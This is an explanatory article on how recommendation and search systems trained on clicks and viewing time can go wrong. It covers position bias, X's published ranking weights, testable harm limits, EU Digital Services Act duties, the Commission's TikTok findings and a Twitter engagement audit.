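# Evaluating the risks of recommendation and search systems trained on live clicks

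## How a system learns from clicks, and how the loop goes wrong

A recommendation system picks items from a large catalogue, such as videos, songs, products or posts, and shows them to a user in some order. A search engine does the same in response to a query. Engineers call the rule that chooses and orders the items a policy. In most large systems, the policy is a statistical model trained on users' past behaviour, such as what they clicked, how long they watched and what they finished. A recorded behaviour used as a training target is called an engagement signal.

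Operators retrain these models regularly, and the production policy (the one now serving users) determines much of the data that will train its successor, because users can only click on what they are shown. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines this feedback loop as a cycle in which people's choices determine the training data and the trained system's output influences their next choices. The loop makes a recommender harder to test cleanly than a model that reads X-rays. A hospital can test the X-ray model on a fixed collection of images that the model had no influence on, whereas an earlier version of the recommender helped to produce its test data.

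### Retrieval, ranking and the log

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code behind For You, its default feed. X's users write about 100 million posts a day, according to *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days* (Jacobs, 2026). The average user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* (Social Media Today). Examining 100 million posts closely each time somebody opens the app would take too much computation, so the system works in two stages. Retrieval uses relatively little computation to cut the catalogue down to a manageable set of candidates, and ranking then puts those candidates in order.

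X (2026) describes both stages in the notes published with its May release. Posts from accounts the user follows come from a store of recent posts. To find posts from other accounts, X uses a "two-tower" model, which has two encoders. One turns the user's features and past activity into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a similarity score, and the posts with the highest scores go on to the next stage. A post's embedding does not depend on the user, so the system can compute it once and reuse it for everyone.

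Ranking uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. For each candidate it estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of 15 actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting the author and reporting the post to moderators. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one number:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, but people still set the weights that determine how much each predicted action adds to a post's score. X published these weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a post and a 0.5% chance that they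 will copy its link. The like adds 0.05 to the score and the copied link adds 0.1, twice as much, even though it is far less likely. The weight for reporting a post is −234. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day, explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, and that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

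The weights also change. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, an outsider's reading of X's successive code releases, Mick traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between. A policy can thus change between two retrainings, so an evaluator needs a record of both the weights and the model to know which policy produced a given stretch of data.

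The system keeps a log while users scroll. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes a search engine's log, which records the query with its context, the ranking shown to the user, and whether the user clicked each result (1) or not (0). A feed's log has a similar structure, but it has no query and records more kinds of behaviour, including viewing time. The policy that was running when the system recorded the data is called the logging policy for those data.

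In training, each displayed item in the log becomes one example, with the user's history and the item's features as input and the recorded behaviour as the answer. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the answers as closely as possible. The operator then releases the new model, and a new log begins. Jacobs reported in January that X expected to update its model every few weeks. There is also a faster loop that needs no retraining. According to Social Media Today, X's model bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, so today's feed changes tomorrow's input.

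In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a change to both stages. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes a ranking model that better predicts how long a user will view a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read all the way through. The retrieval model matters more for the feedback loop. A few users may still come across a good post that is ranked too low, but a stranger's post that retrieval misses gets no readers through that route. Almost nobody can then read it to the end, so the next retrieval model is trained with little or no evidence that anybody would.

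It is unclear how far the change has gone. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that Musk's post does not establish that the new models serve all users. X has also not disclosed how much influence the models have compared with likes and replies. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update*, a later article from November with advice on gaining followers, asserts that strangers discover an account through posts that are read to the end, but it offers no evidence.

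### Two equally good results

A small constructed example contains most of the difficulty. A search engine returns two results, A and B, for the same query. They are equally good: of the users who look at either one, 40% click it. The first model happened to put A on top. Every user looks at rank 1, and half of them go on to look at rank 2. After 1,000 searches the figures are these:

| | A (rank 1) | B (rank 2) |
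|---|---|---|
| Times displayed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Times a user looked | 1,000 | 500 |
| Clicks | 400 | 200 |
| Clicks per display | 40% | 20% |
| Clicks per look | 40% | 40% |

The log records displays and clicks but not looks, so anyone who has only the log can't see the second row or the last. A model trained to predict clicks per display will rate A twice as highly as B and put A on top again. The next 1,000 searches will again produce about 400 clicks for A and 200 for B, so the next model will keep the same order. If the first model had happened to put B on top, the log would show the same advantage for B.

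Position bias is the tendency of users to look at, and so click, higher-placed items more, whatever their quality. Joachims and colleagues model the probability of a click as the probability that the user examines the result multiplied by the probability that the user clicks it after examining it. In their simplest model, the probability of examination depends only on the result's rank. A click shows that the user looked at the result, but a missing click is poor evidence because the user may have looked and declined, or may never have looked.

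More data will make an analyst who checks only for statistical significance more certain of a difference that does not exist. After 1,000 searches, the gap of 20 percentage points between A and B is already about ten times its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. After 100,000 searches, it is about a hundred times its standard error.

Even if B were almost twice as good as A, it could stay below A indefinitely. Suppose a fraction *b* of the users who look at B click it. At rank 2, its logged click rate is 0.5 × *b*. B overtakes A only if that rate exceeds 0.4, which requires *b* to be above 0.8.

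The example is more extreme than most real systems. On X, no single post can stay at the top for long, because the feed drops posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen, as Antipov reports. But what the model has learned about authors, topics and formats can carry over from one day's posts to the next. Search over a stable collection of documents is closer to the example.

### A misleading log, a wrong target, a changed user

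In the example, A could end up permanently on top for three different reasons, and the remedy for one does not fix the others.

In this example, the log is an inaccurate record of what users like. The familiar cause is position bias, and an analyst who knows how often users look at each rank can correct for it by dividing the click rate by that frequency, so 20% divided by one half gives back 40%. Exposure is how often an item, topic or source appears on users' screens, and the correction fails for items that have none. Suppose 90% of users would click a result C, but retrieval never returns it. C then has no displays and no clicks, so the analyst has nothing to divide. Joachims and colleagues state formally that their corrected estimate is right on average only if every relevant item had a chance above zero that its relevance would show up in the data.

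Some of X's rules are relevant to the same problem. The August code lifts new posts with few views, from accounts with few followers, to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. The average user sees 20 to 30 posts a day, so a post in that position does little harm to the feed but still reaches some people. Antipov also notes that X's ranking counts a complaint only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. This excludes complaints from people who arrive through a link in a group chat and complain together, who are not a fair sample of the post's ordinary viewers.

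A log can also be wrong because of simple counting errors. In late November 2026 Musk said that X had been counting the time users spent on videos twice on iOS, and that a fix should reduce the number of poor-quality videos in people's feeds, according to Playtech's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste*. If so, a four-second pause would have been logged as eight seconds. This account rests on one report of one statement. Musk did not say when the fault began or how many users it affected, so nobody outside X can tell whether it distorted the new viewing-time model announced in October. Correcting for position bias would not fix an error like this, which matters more the more heavily a policy relies on viewing time.

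Clicks can be the wrong target even when the log is perfect. Suppose people click A because its headline promises something the page does not deliver, while B answers their question. Each is still clicked by 40% of the people who look at it. Correcting for position measures those clicks accurately but scores A and B equally, even though only B helps the person searching. Musk described a real case in September 2024, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk breaks down how X's algorithm really works*. X's algorithm treated forwarding a post to friends as a strong sign of liking it, and if the true reason was outrage, he wrote, "we are currently not smart enough to realise that". Two years later, the August weights still gave copying a link 40 times the weight of a like.

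Reading to the end may be a better signal than a like, but the same objection applies. Tom's Guide says that an outrageous claim or a deliberately suspenseful story can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can. The two October targets, completion and viewing time, can also rank posts differently. If 90% of people finish a five-second post and 30% finish a one-minute post, the short post ranks higher on completion, but the long one ranks higher on viewing time because its finishers alone bring the average to 18 seconds. Even if both measurements were perfectly accurate, they wouldn't show which post people were glad to have read.

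X seems to have accepted part of this argument about replies. Its code now has labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, which Mick quotes, the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts labeled as pushing for replies. Those replies are real and X counts them correctly, but it has evidently decided that they are not worth pursuing. Mick could not confirm that the rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code.

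The system can also change the users. Suppose A and B began equally appealing, but after a year of seeing A on top, people have grown used to it. Of those who look at each result, 50% now click A and 30% click B. Correcting the log for position gives these same figures, and this time they are right. A survey would also show that users now prefer A, but they prefer it because of an accidental ordering. Whether this counts as harm depends on the subject. It matters little if people get used to one recipe site, but it might matter more if the same process changes which news sources they trust. Evidence for such effects is harder to get than evidence of position bias, and much of it comes from simulations. In one set of simulations, Barlacchi and colleagues found that individual users' consumption grew steadily less varied as the loop ran.

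Swapping the two results for a random group of users distinguishes some of these cases. B at rank 1 gets 40%, as A did, if the log was misleading, but only 30% if the users have changed. B also gets 40% if clicks are the wrong target, so to find that problem the evaluator has to ask users what they thought of the page. Their answers won't show whether their tastes have changed. For that, the evaluator needs records from before the change or a comparison with people who saw something else.

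### Offline evaluation and the A/B test

Offline evaluation judges a new policy from existing data, without showing its results to users. One crude method uses an old log and gives a policy credit whenever the item it would put first is one that a user clicked. In the example, this awards 400 points to the policy that keeps A on top and 200 to the one that promotes B. The test inherits the logging policy's bias and so favors policies that rank items the same way. Another method uses labels from experts who grade each result for relevance. Their grades avoid the position bias in clicks, but Joachims and colleagues list other problems. Expert labels are expensive, and for tasks such as searching one person's own files they are often impossible to get. Experts also grade only the most promising documents, and the usual practice treats everything ungraded as irrelevant, which can leave result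 C, which was never retrieved, at the same disadvantage as before.

In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns live users to two policies and compares the results. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the policy. If half the users get A first and the other half get B first, each group makes about 0.6 clicks per search (0.4 at the top and 0.2 below), and the test correctly shows a tie where the crude offline test showed two to one. Musk accompanied the October announcement with a chart of rising time spent on X, and Tom's Guide objected that he had given no evidence separating the effect of the new models from that of other changes. An A/B test would supply that evidence. The method still measures only the outcome that the operator chose, so a test scored on clicks cannot reveal that clicks are the wrong target. A two-week test is also unlikely to detect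 a change in taste that takes a year. Barlacchi and colleagues count short observation windows and the restrictions that platforms place on experiments among the main limits of online experiments.

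## Writing down the harms to rule out and the evidence required

Before running any test, offline or live, an evaluator has to settle what would count as harm. "The feed might be bad for teenagers" is a reasonable worry, but no experiment could refute it, because it leaves open what the damage is, how much is too much and what the teenagers would otherwise see. A testable claim has five parts: the harm, the users affected, the measure, the comparison policy and the limit. Here are two such claims, with illustrative figures:

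| | Video feed | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Repeated exposure to weight-loss videos | Wrong advice on the dose of a medicine |
| Users affected | Adults who watched exactly one such video in the four weeks before the trial | People who search for the dose of a common medicine |
| Measure | Weight-loss videos shown per user in the week after the twelfth weekly retraining | Share of searches with a wrong dose on any of the top three pages |
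| Comparison policy | A frozen reference policy | A frozen reference policy |
| Limit | At most 1.25 times the reference average, and at most 1% of users above 30 videos | At most 1 search in 1,000, and no more than under the reference policy |

A frozen reference policy is an old version that engineers no longer retrain but that keeps serving a small random group of users.

### The video claim, part by part

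The worry behind the video claim comes from a current legal case. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission announced that the feed may harm users through "rabbit holes", where the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, gives the Commission's example of a user who repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos and so receives more of them. The Commission thinks this repetition may deepen body dissatisfaction, lower self-esteem or worsen an existing eating disorder.

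The claim in the table is about exposure, which is a proxy for the harm people fear. An operator can count every weight-loss video it shows, but to learn whether someone's eating disorder has got worse, it would have to ask, and many people would not answer. Using this proxy assumes that more such videos do more harm. An evaluator should write that assumption beside the claim, because passing the test would not show that nobody became ill.

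The group of users has to be fixed before the trial starts, because otherwise the policy being tested can change who is counted. Suppose the evaluator includes everyone who watches a weight-loss video during the twelve weeks. Under the frozen policy, 100 keen users watch 20 such videos each. The production policy shows the same 100 people 30 each, and it also shows 6 each to 200 casual users who would otherwise have seen none. The average under the production policy is then (100 × 30 + 200 × 6) / 300 = 14. The production policy appears to be 30% better than the frozen policy, although it has increased exposure for all 300 users.

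Minors need a separate claim because a pooled result can hide a large rise in their exposure. If minors make up 5% of the group and start from the same level of exposure as adults, and their exposure triples while that of adults rises by 10%, the combined ratio is 0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 3, or about 1.2. That is within a limit of 1.25.

The measure counts videos because a percentage can hide an increase. A user who watches 200 videos a day, 2% of them about weight loss, sees four weight-loss videos. If a new policy keeps the share at 2% but leads the user to watch 300 videos, the number rises to six. An average can also hide a small group with very high exposure. For example, 1,000 users average 10 weight-loss videos a week if everyone sees 10, or if 900 see 4 and the other 100 see 64. The limit therefore also caps the number of users who see more than 30 a week.

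On a large platform, another model will usually decide which videos count as weight-loss videos. If this classifier finds 80% of them under both policies, the ratio is unaffected. But a retrained policy may come to favour videos that the classifier is more likely to miss because their makers avoid the usual weight-loss terms. Suppose the true averages are 10 under the frozen policy and 18 under the production policy, and the classifier finds 80% of the first and 60% of the second. The measured averages are then 8 and 10.8, so a true ratio of 1.8 appears as 1.35. Human reviewers should therefore check a random sample of videos from each policy, including videos the classifier did not flag.

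### Why "no worse than the production policy" is a weak comparison

The production policy is the easiest baseline because it is already running and serves nearly everybody. Comparing a new version with it is a good way to catch sudden deterioration but can miss gradual change. Suppose each weekly version shows 5% more weight-loss videos than the one before, and the test is too small to detect a 5% difference. Every version passes and becomes the baseline for the next. After twelve releases, exposure is about 1.8 times its starting level (1.05¹²), and after a year it is more than twelve times that level. A real feed would probably level off long before then, but the feedback loop makes some drift in one direction plausible.

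Comparing a new policy with the production policy also doesn't rule out harms that the production policy already causes. If the production policy sends people down rabbit holes, a successor that does so at the same rate would count as no worse.

The frozen reference policy keeps the standard fixed, but it does not fully solve this second problem. Although engineers no longer retrain it, it still responds to each user's recent history, so it may also follow one weight-loss video with twenty more. A ratio of 1.0 would then show only that twelve retrainings had not made the repetition worse. The frozen policy also becomes outdated as the catalogue changes. If the operator suspects that a particular training target causes the harm, comparing against a policy trained without that target is more informative. For instance, to measure how much repetition comes from optimising for viewing time, the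 operator would run a version that ignores viewing time.

### Setting the limit

A multiple such as 1.25 is hard to defend by itself. A doctor who treats eating disorders may have an opinion on whether 30 weight-loss videos a week is too many for a vulnerable person, but will have no reason to prefer 1.25 to 1.5. It is better to agree on a cap first and derive the multiple from it. Suppose the doctor and the operator accept that no more than 1% of users should receive over 30 videos a week, and the evaluator finds that 1% of users under the frozen policy receive more than 24. If every user's count rose by a quarter, 1% would receive more than 30, so the limit is 1.25. Real increases are seldom uniform, so the evaluator still has to check directly that no more than 1% of users receive over 30.

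The Commission's announcement of its findings did not give a number of videos at which harm begins, and any cap will rest partly on judgement. The operator should be open about that and write down its reason for the cap so that critics can dispute it.

The limit of 1.25 should apply to the top of the confidence interval. Suppose the production policy shows 1.10 times as many weight-loss videos as the reference, and the counts vary so much between users that their standard deviation is three times their average. With *n* users in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 3 × √(2/*n*). For 1,000 users per group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, is 0.85 to 1.43. A conventional test would find no significant difference because the interval includes 1, and a careless evaluator could conclude that the policy is safe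 when the data are also compatible with a 43% rise. With 10,000 users per group, the interval narrows to 1.01 to 1.20. The increase is then statistically significant, but the policy passes because the top of the interval is below 1.25.

People who stand to gain from a release should not set the limit on its harms. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) examines internal company documents that came out in American lawsuits over harm to minors. According to these documents, TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools cut usage by no more than 5%. This limit is precise and measurable, but it guards against lost usage rather than harm to users. Many of the documents became public through plaintiffs' filings, so they may not fairly represent how the company makes decisions. Still, the example shows what can happen when the same managers are responsible for both growth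 and safety.

It would be better to give the decision to somebody whose pay doesn't depend on engagement, advised by clinicians and people who have had the illness in question. That person should record the limit, the date and their reasons before anyone sees a result. New research may justify changing the limit later, but the change should apply only to future releases.

### A search engine can meet some limits before release

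For the search claim, the unit to count is a search, because the engine may have little information about the person typing. Pharmacists read the top three pages for each sampled query, without knowing which policy returned them, and compare the stated doses with the official leaflet. This check is useful because clicks could easily be a poor guide to accuracy, since a page that promises a quick cure may attract more of them than a dull and accurate one.

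A failure limit of 1 in 1,000 determines how many searches the pharmacists must grade. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 searches would contain no failures only about 5% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. But if 90% of searches use common phrasings, the sample includes only about 300 with unusual wording, and a clean result among those rules out little more than a failure rate above 1 in 100. Unusual queries should have a larger sample of their own because the model has had few such clicks to learn from.

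An evaluator can compare two policies on such rare failures without asking pharmacists to review every query, because both policies will return the same three pages for most queries. If the policies differ on 5% of searches, the evaluator can run 60,000 queries through both and send pharmacists only the 3,000 with different results.

All of this can happen offline, with recorded queries. Offline tests cannot settle the video claim, because it concerns the policy that will exist after twelve retrainings, and users haven't yet made the clicks that will train it. The search result covers only the version tested, so the pharmacists have to repeat the work when the model changes.

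### The duties in European law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires something close to these claims from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess systemic risks at least once a year. Chapman and Steinberg list the four categories: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; risks to civic discourse, elections and public security; and risks to public health and minors, including their mental wellbeing. Services must also assess these risks before deploying a function likely to have a critical impact on them. Ordinary weekly retraining probably doesn't meet that threshold, but a new training target for the whole feed might.

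Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34(2)(a) requires a company to consider whether and how the design of its recommender influences the risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures, tailored to the specific systemic risks identified", and the measures it lists include testing and adapting the recommender.

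The Act contains no numerical limits. The law firm Slaughter and May complains in a client briefing that companies should be able to know with reasonable certainty how to comply, but neither the Act nor official guidance sets out the relevant risks clearly. The Act mentions addictive behaviour only in its recitals, introductory paragraphs without formal legal force. The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and of what companies do about them. This overview might have filled the gap, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critical study of the Board's first report, finds that report largely a descriptive compilation.

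Article 35 requires measures to be effective, and a company can hardly show that they are without saying what harm they reduce, for whom and by how much. The law firm's complaint would carry weight if the Commission fined a company for exceeding a limit that nobody had published, but it is a weaker excuse for a company that sets no limit at all.

### What the Commission found at TikTok

The European Commission has been investigating TikTok under the Act since early 2024. On 6 February it published its first findings of the year, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission's preliminary view was that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors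 spend on the app at night and how often users open it. On that view, TikTok's assessment left out the measure that the five-part claim calls for.

The Commission also doubted TikTok's remedies, saying that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks (including at night), and adapt the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*).

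According to SCL, the Commission's November findings concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its algorithm could draw users into rabbit holes. The Commission also considered the safeguards ineffective. Measures to diversify the feed did not sufficiently reduce how often users saw similar videos, and pressing "not interested" might not change the feed, because the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time than to the user's stated choice.

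A ranking model can put a video first even when the user has marked its topic "not interested". Suppose a model gives each video one point for every second it predicts the user will watch, and subtracts ten points if the user has marked the topic "not interested". The user has marked weight loss, but the model predicts 40 seconds of viewing for a weight-loss video and 25 for a cooking video. The weight-loss video scores 30 and still ranks first. The user may well have watched earlier weight-loss videos for so long because they were upsetting.

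TikTok's own reports already contained parts of a testable claim, including a possible harm and a group at particular risk. Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025) quotes the company's 2024 risk assessment, in which TikTok accepted that a concentration of videos about extreme dieting and body image might affect mental wellbeing, particularly among younger users. The company's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may become a problem when repeated.

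Isola found no statement in the 2025 assessment of how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium", partly on evidence of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so, as Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The rating also covers a whole category of "online engagement risks", which makes it difficult to tell how TikTok judged rabbit holes, or how it judged them for minors and adults separately.

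Better evidence may well exist inside the company. Chapman and Steinberg describe detailed internal tracking at both TikTok and Meta, including studies suggesting that each had classed millions of American minors as showing "objectively harmful usage" or "problematic use". Little of this data appears in the companies' European risk assessments. The same documents show that often fewer than 2% of minors used the safety tools, so counting the tools is no substitute for measuring their effect.

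The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make the controls easier to find and use, and "regularly test its algorithm", according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. Removing viewing time would eliminate one cause of rabbit holes, but a feed trained on likes could still narrow. Regular testing would detect that only if TikTok measured repetition. The request, as reported, specifies neither a measure nor a threshold, but the video claim above could supply both.

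In a statement quoted by Engadget, TikTok also rejected these Commission findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort the platform's architecture. Outsiders cannot settle the point about viewing time without seeing either the ranking weights or an experiment that records what happens to a feed after its user presses "not interested".

TikTok can now respond, and the Commission will consult the Board before it decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. No final decision had appeared by 30 November, when a European Commission (2026) digest still described the breach as preliminary.

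The case could also end without a fine. On the same day, the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding, thirteen months after preliminary findings about how Facebook and Instagram handle reports of illegal content (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*). Meta committed to putting the reporting tool within two clicks, where users previously needed 11 to 20. Anyone with an account can check that. A commitment on repeated weight-loss videos could be just as specific, but checking it would require access to TikTok's logs.

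## Checking whether clicks reflect what users want

An operator who trains a feed on viewing time assumes that people spend the most time watching what they most want to see. This may hold for cooking videos but not for politics, or for most adults but not for teenagers. The operator can check this assumption by asking users about items they have just seen and comparing the answers with their behaviour. Researchers call these answers stated preferences, to distinguish them from preferences inferred from clicks.

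### Comparing two orders

The operator should draw users at random, then draw several items to ask about from everything the feed showed each of them. A sample of clicked posts would leave out everything people scrolled past, and a sample drawn from the whole log would consist mostly of what heavy users saw. The wording of the question also matters, because someone may find a grim war report worth their time without wanting more like it. Facebook has asked whether a post was worth the user's time and, separately, whether the user wants more or fewer posts like it, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of platform staff and academics.

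The evaluator checks whether the model's predicted click rates rank each user's sampled posts in the same order as the user's answers. The evaluator takes pairs of posts on the same topic that one user rated differently, and counts how often the post with the higher predicted click rate also got the better answer. Random guessing would match the answers on half the pairs. The predictions should all assume the same place on the screen, because position bias would otherwise distort the order.

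If clicks and answers agree on 70% of 900 pairs about everyday subjects and on 35% of 100 pairs about politics, overall agreement is (630 + 35) / 1,000, or 66.5%. The overall figure looks tolerable even though clicks on politics match the answers less often than a coin toss would. User groups with their own harm claim, such as minors, need the same breakdown.

No signal will match users' answers every time, because people are inconsistent. Suppose users rate pairs of posts twice, a week apart, and put 80% of the pairs in the same order both times. If their errors are random, even a perfect signal would match one round of answers on only about 89% of pairs (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80).

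Cunningham and colleagues point out a less obvious problem. Many policies rank posts by both predicted engagement and some measure of quality, which distorts the relation between the two among the posts that users see. Suppose clicks and quality are unrelated across a catalogue, so that a quarter of posts are high on both, a quarter are low on both, and the rest are high on only one. If the policy drops the posts that are low on both, half of the high-click posts in the feed are high-quality, but all of the low-click posts are, because only their quality got them in. An evaluator looking at the feed would conclude that clicks are a sign of poor quality. The operator can avoid this by showing users a few randomly chosen candidates, whatever their score, and asking about those.

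### The case for clicks, and against

Clicks are much more plentiful than survey answers. If an operator attaches a survey to one in a thousand displays and 5% of users answer, a million displays yield 50 answers. At a 5% click rate, the same displays yield 50,000 clicks.

Clicks and viewing time reflect what people do more directly than survey answers. Anyone can say they want documentaries, but watching one takes an hour. This makes viewing time harder to fake than a survey answer, at least for one person acting alone. Organised groups may not face the same difficulty, since Cunningham and colleagues note that people can game engagement. A group also can't easily flood a survey when the platform picks respondents at random.

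The best evidence for engagement signals comes from retention, meaning whether people keep using a service. In experiments that Cunningham and colleagues collect, Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, and their time on the site fell by 20% on average over three months. On Instagram, the fall was 10%. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Chronological order also raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. These comparisons somewhat overstate the case for clicks, because the feeds tested against chronological order also used quality terms and other corrections.

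Clicks can misrepresent what users want because some headlines promise more than the page delivers. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mixture of clicks and viewing time. It reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run, so clicks had been a poor guide even to the company's own goal. Workshop participants said more generally that slower, more deliberate acts, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, are worth more for retention than quick ones.

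Outrage is the other worry. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that users were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, an effect much stronger than that of emotional language. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that the closer a post gets to the limit of what the site allows, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

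We can't tell from sharing patterns alone whether the algorithm is at fault. Hostile posts may spread because people deliberately follow hostile accounts and enjoy them. Separating these explanations requires holding the choice of accounts fixed and asking users about individual posts.

### The audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for them. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the participant followed. The baseline was this chronological feed, which reflects whom people chose to follow but not the ranking algorithm.

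Participants then saw the twenty or so tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. For each tweet, they reported what the author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged the author's leaning, whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how the tweet changed their own view of each side. The researchers had publicly registered their outcomes and analysis plan. They also had GPT-4, a language model, repeat the judgements about the tweets' content, and the results were similar.

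They measured differences in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
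| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows bear on whether engagement reflects what users want. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole, which is mild support for engagement signals. For political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. The 0.18 SD gap for political tweets is not large. If answers were spread evenly over yes, indifferent and no, it would be roughly equivalent to 7 readers in 100 switching from yes to no.

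Readers felt happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that it would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since a platform wants its users to come back.

Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed for each user. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less like it, and filled the feed with the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's feed.

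The improvement was lopsided, however. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed showed fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it changed readers' views of either side. A feed based on what people say they want may therefore show them more of what they already agree with. Asking users can show that a training signal misrepresents their wishes, but satisfying those wishes does not rule out a harm such as growing hostility between parties.

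The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. Civil posts from the other side may have been too rare in that pool for anyone to prefer them. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side, so the problem may be fixable. Both re-rankings were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to them in advance.

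The whole audit has other limits. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The algorithm also influenced the baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

The data are also old. The researchers collected them between 11 and 27 February 2023, before Twitter became X and more than three years before X released the ranking code described earlier. Milli and colleagues (2025) published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025 using the same data. A newer study points in a similar direction. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users and examined which of them the ranking amplified. They trace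 the mismatch between the amplified values and users' own to tensions in engagement itself. X has since announced models that rely more on viewing time and completion, and nobody outside the company has published a comparable check of those signals.

### Surveys, quality labels and controls

An operator that finds a mismatch between clicks and what users want can use several other signals. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Much of their evidence comes from company statements and leaked documents, and it mostly concerns retention, which compulsive use can also raise.

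Item surveys ask about one post, as in the Twitter audit. Five of the seven platforms already used them. Because there are few answers, an operator trains a second model to predict how each user would have answered about every candidate post, and adds the prediction to the ranking score. One platform reported that these predictions typically correlate with real answers at about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

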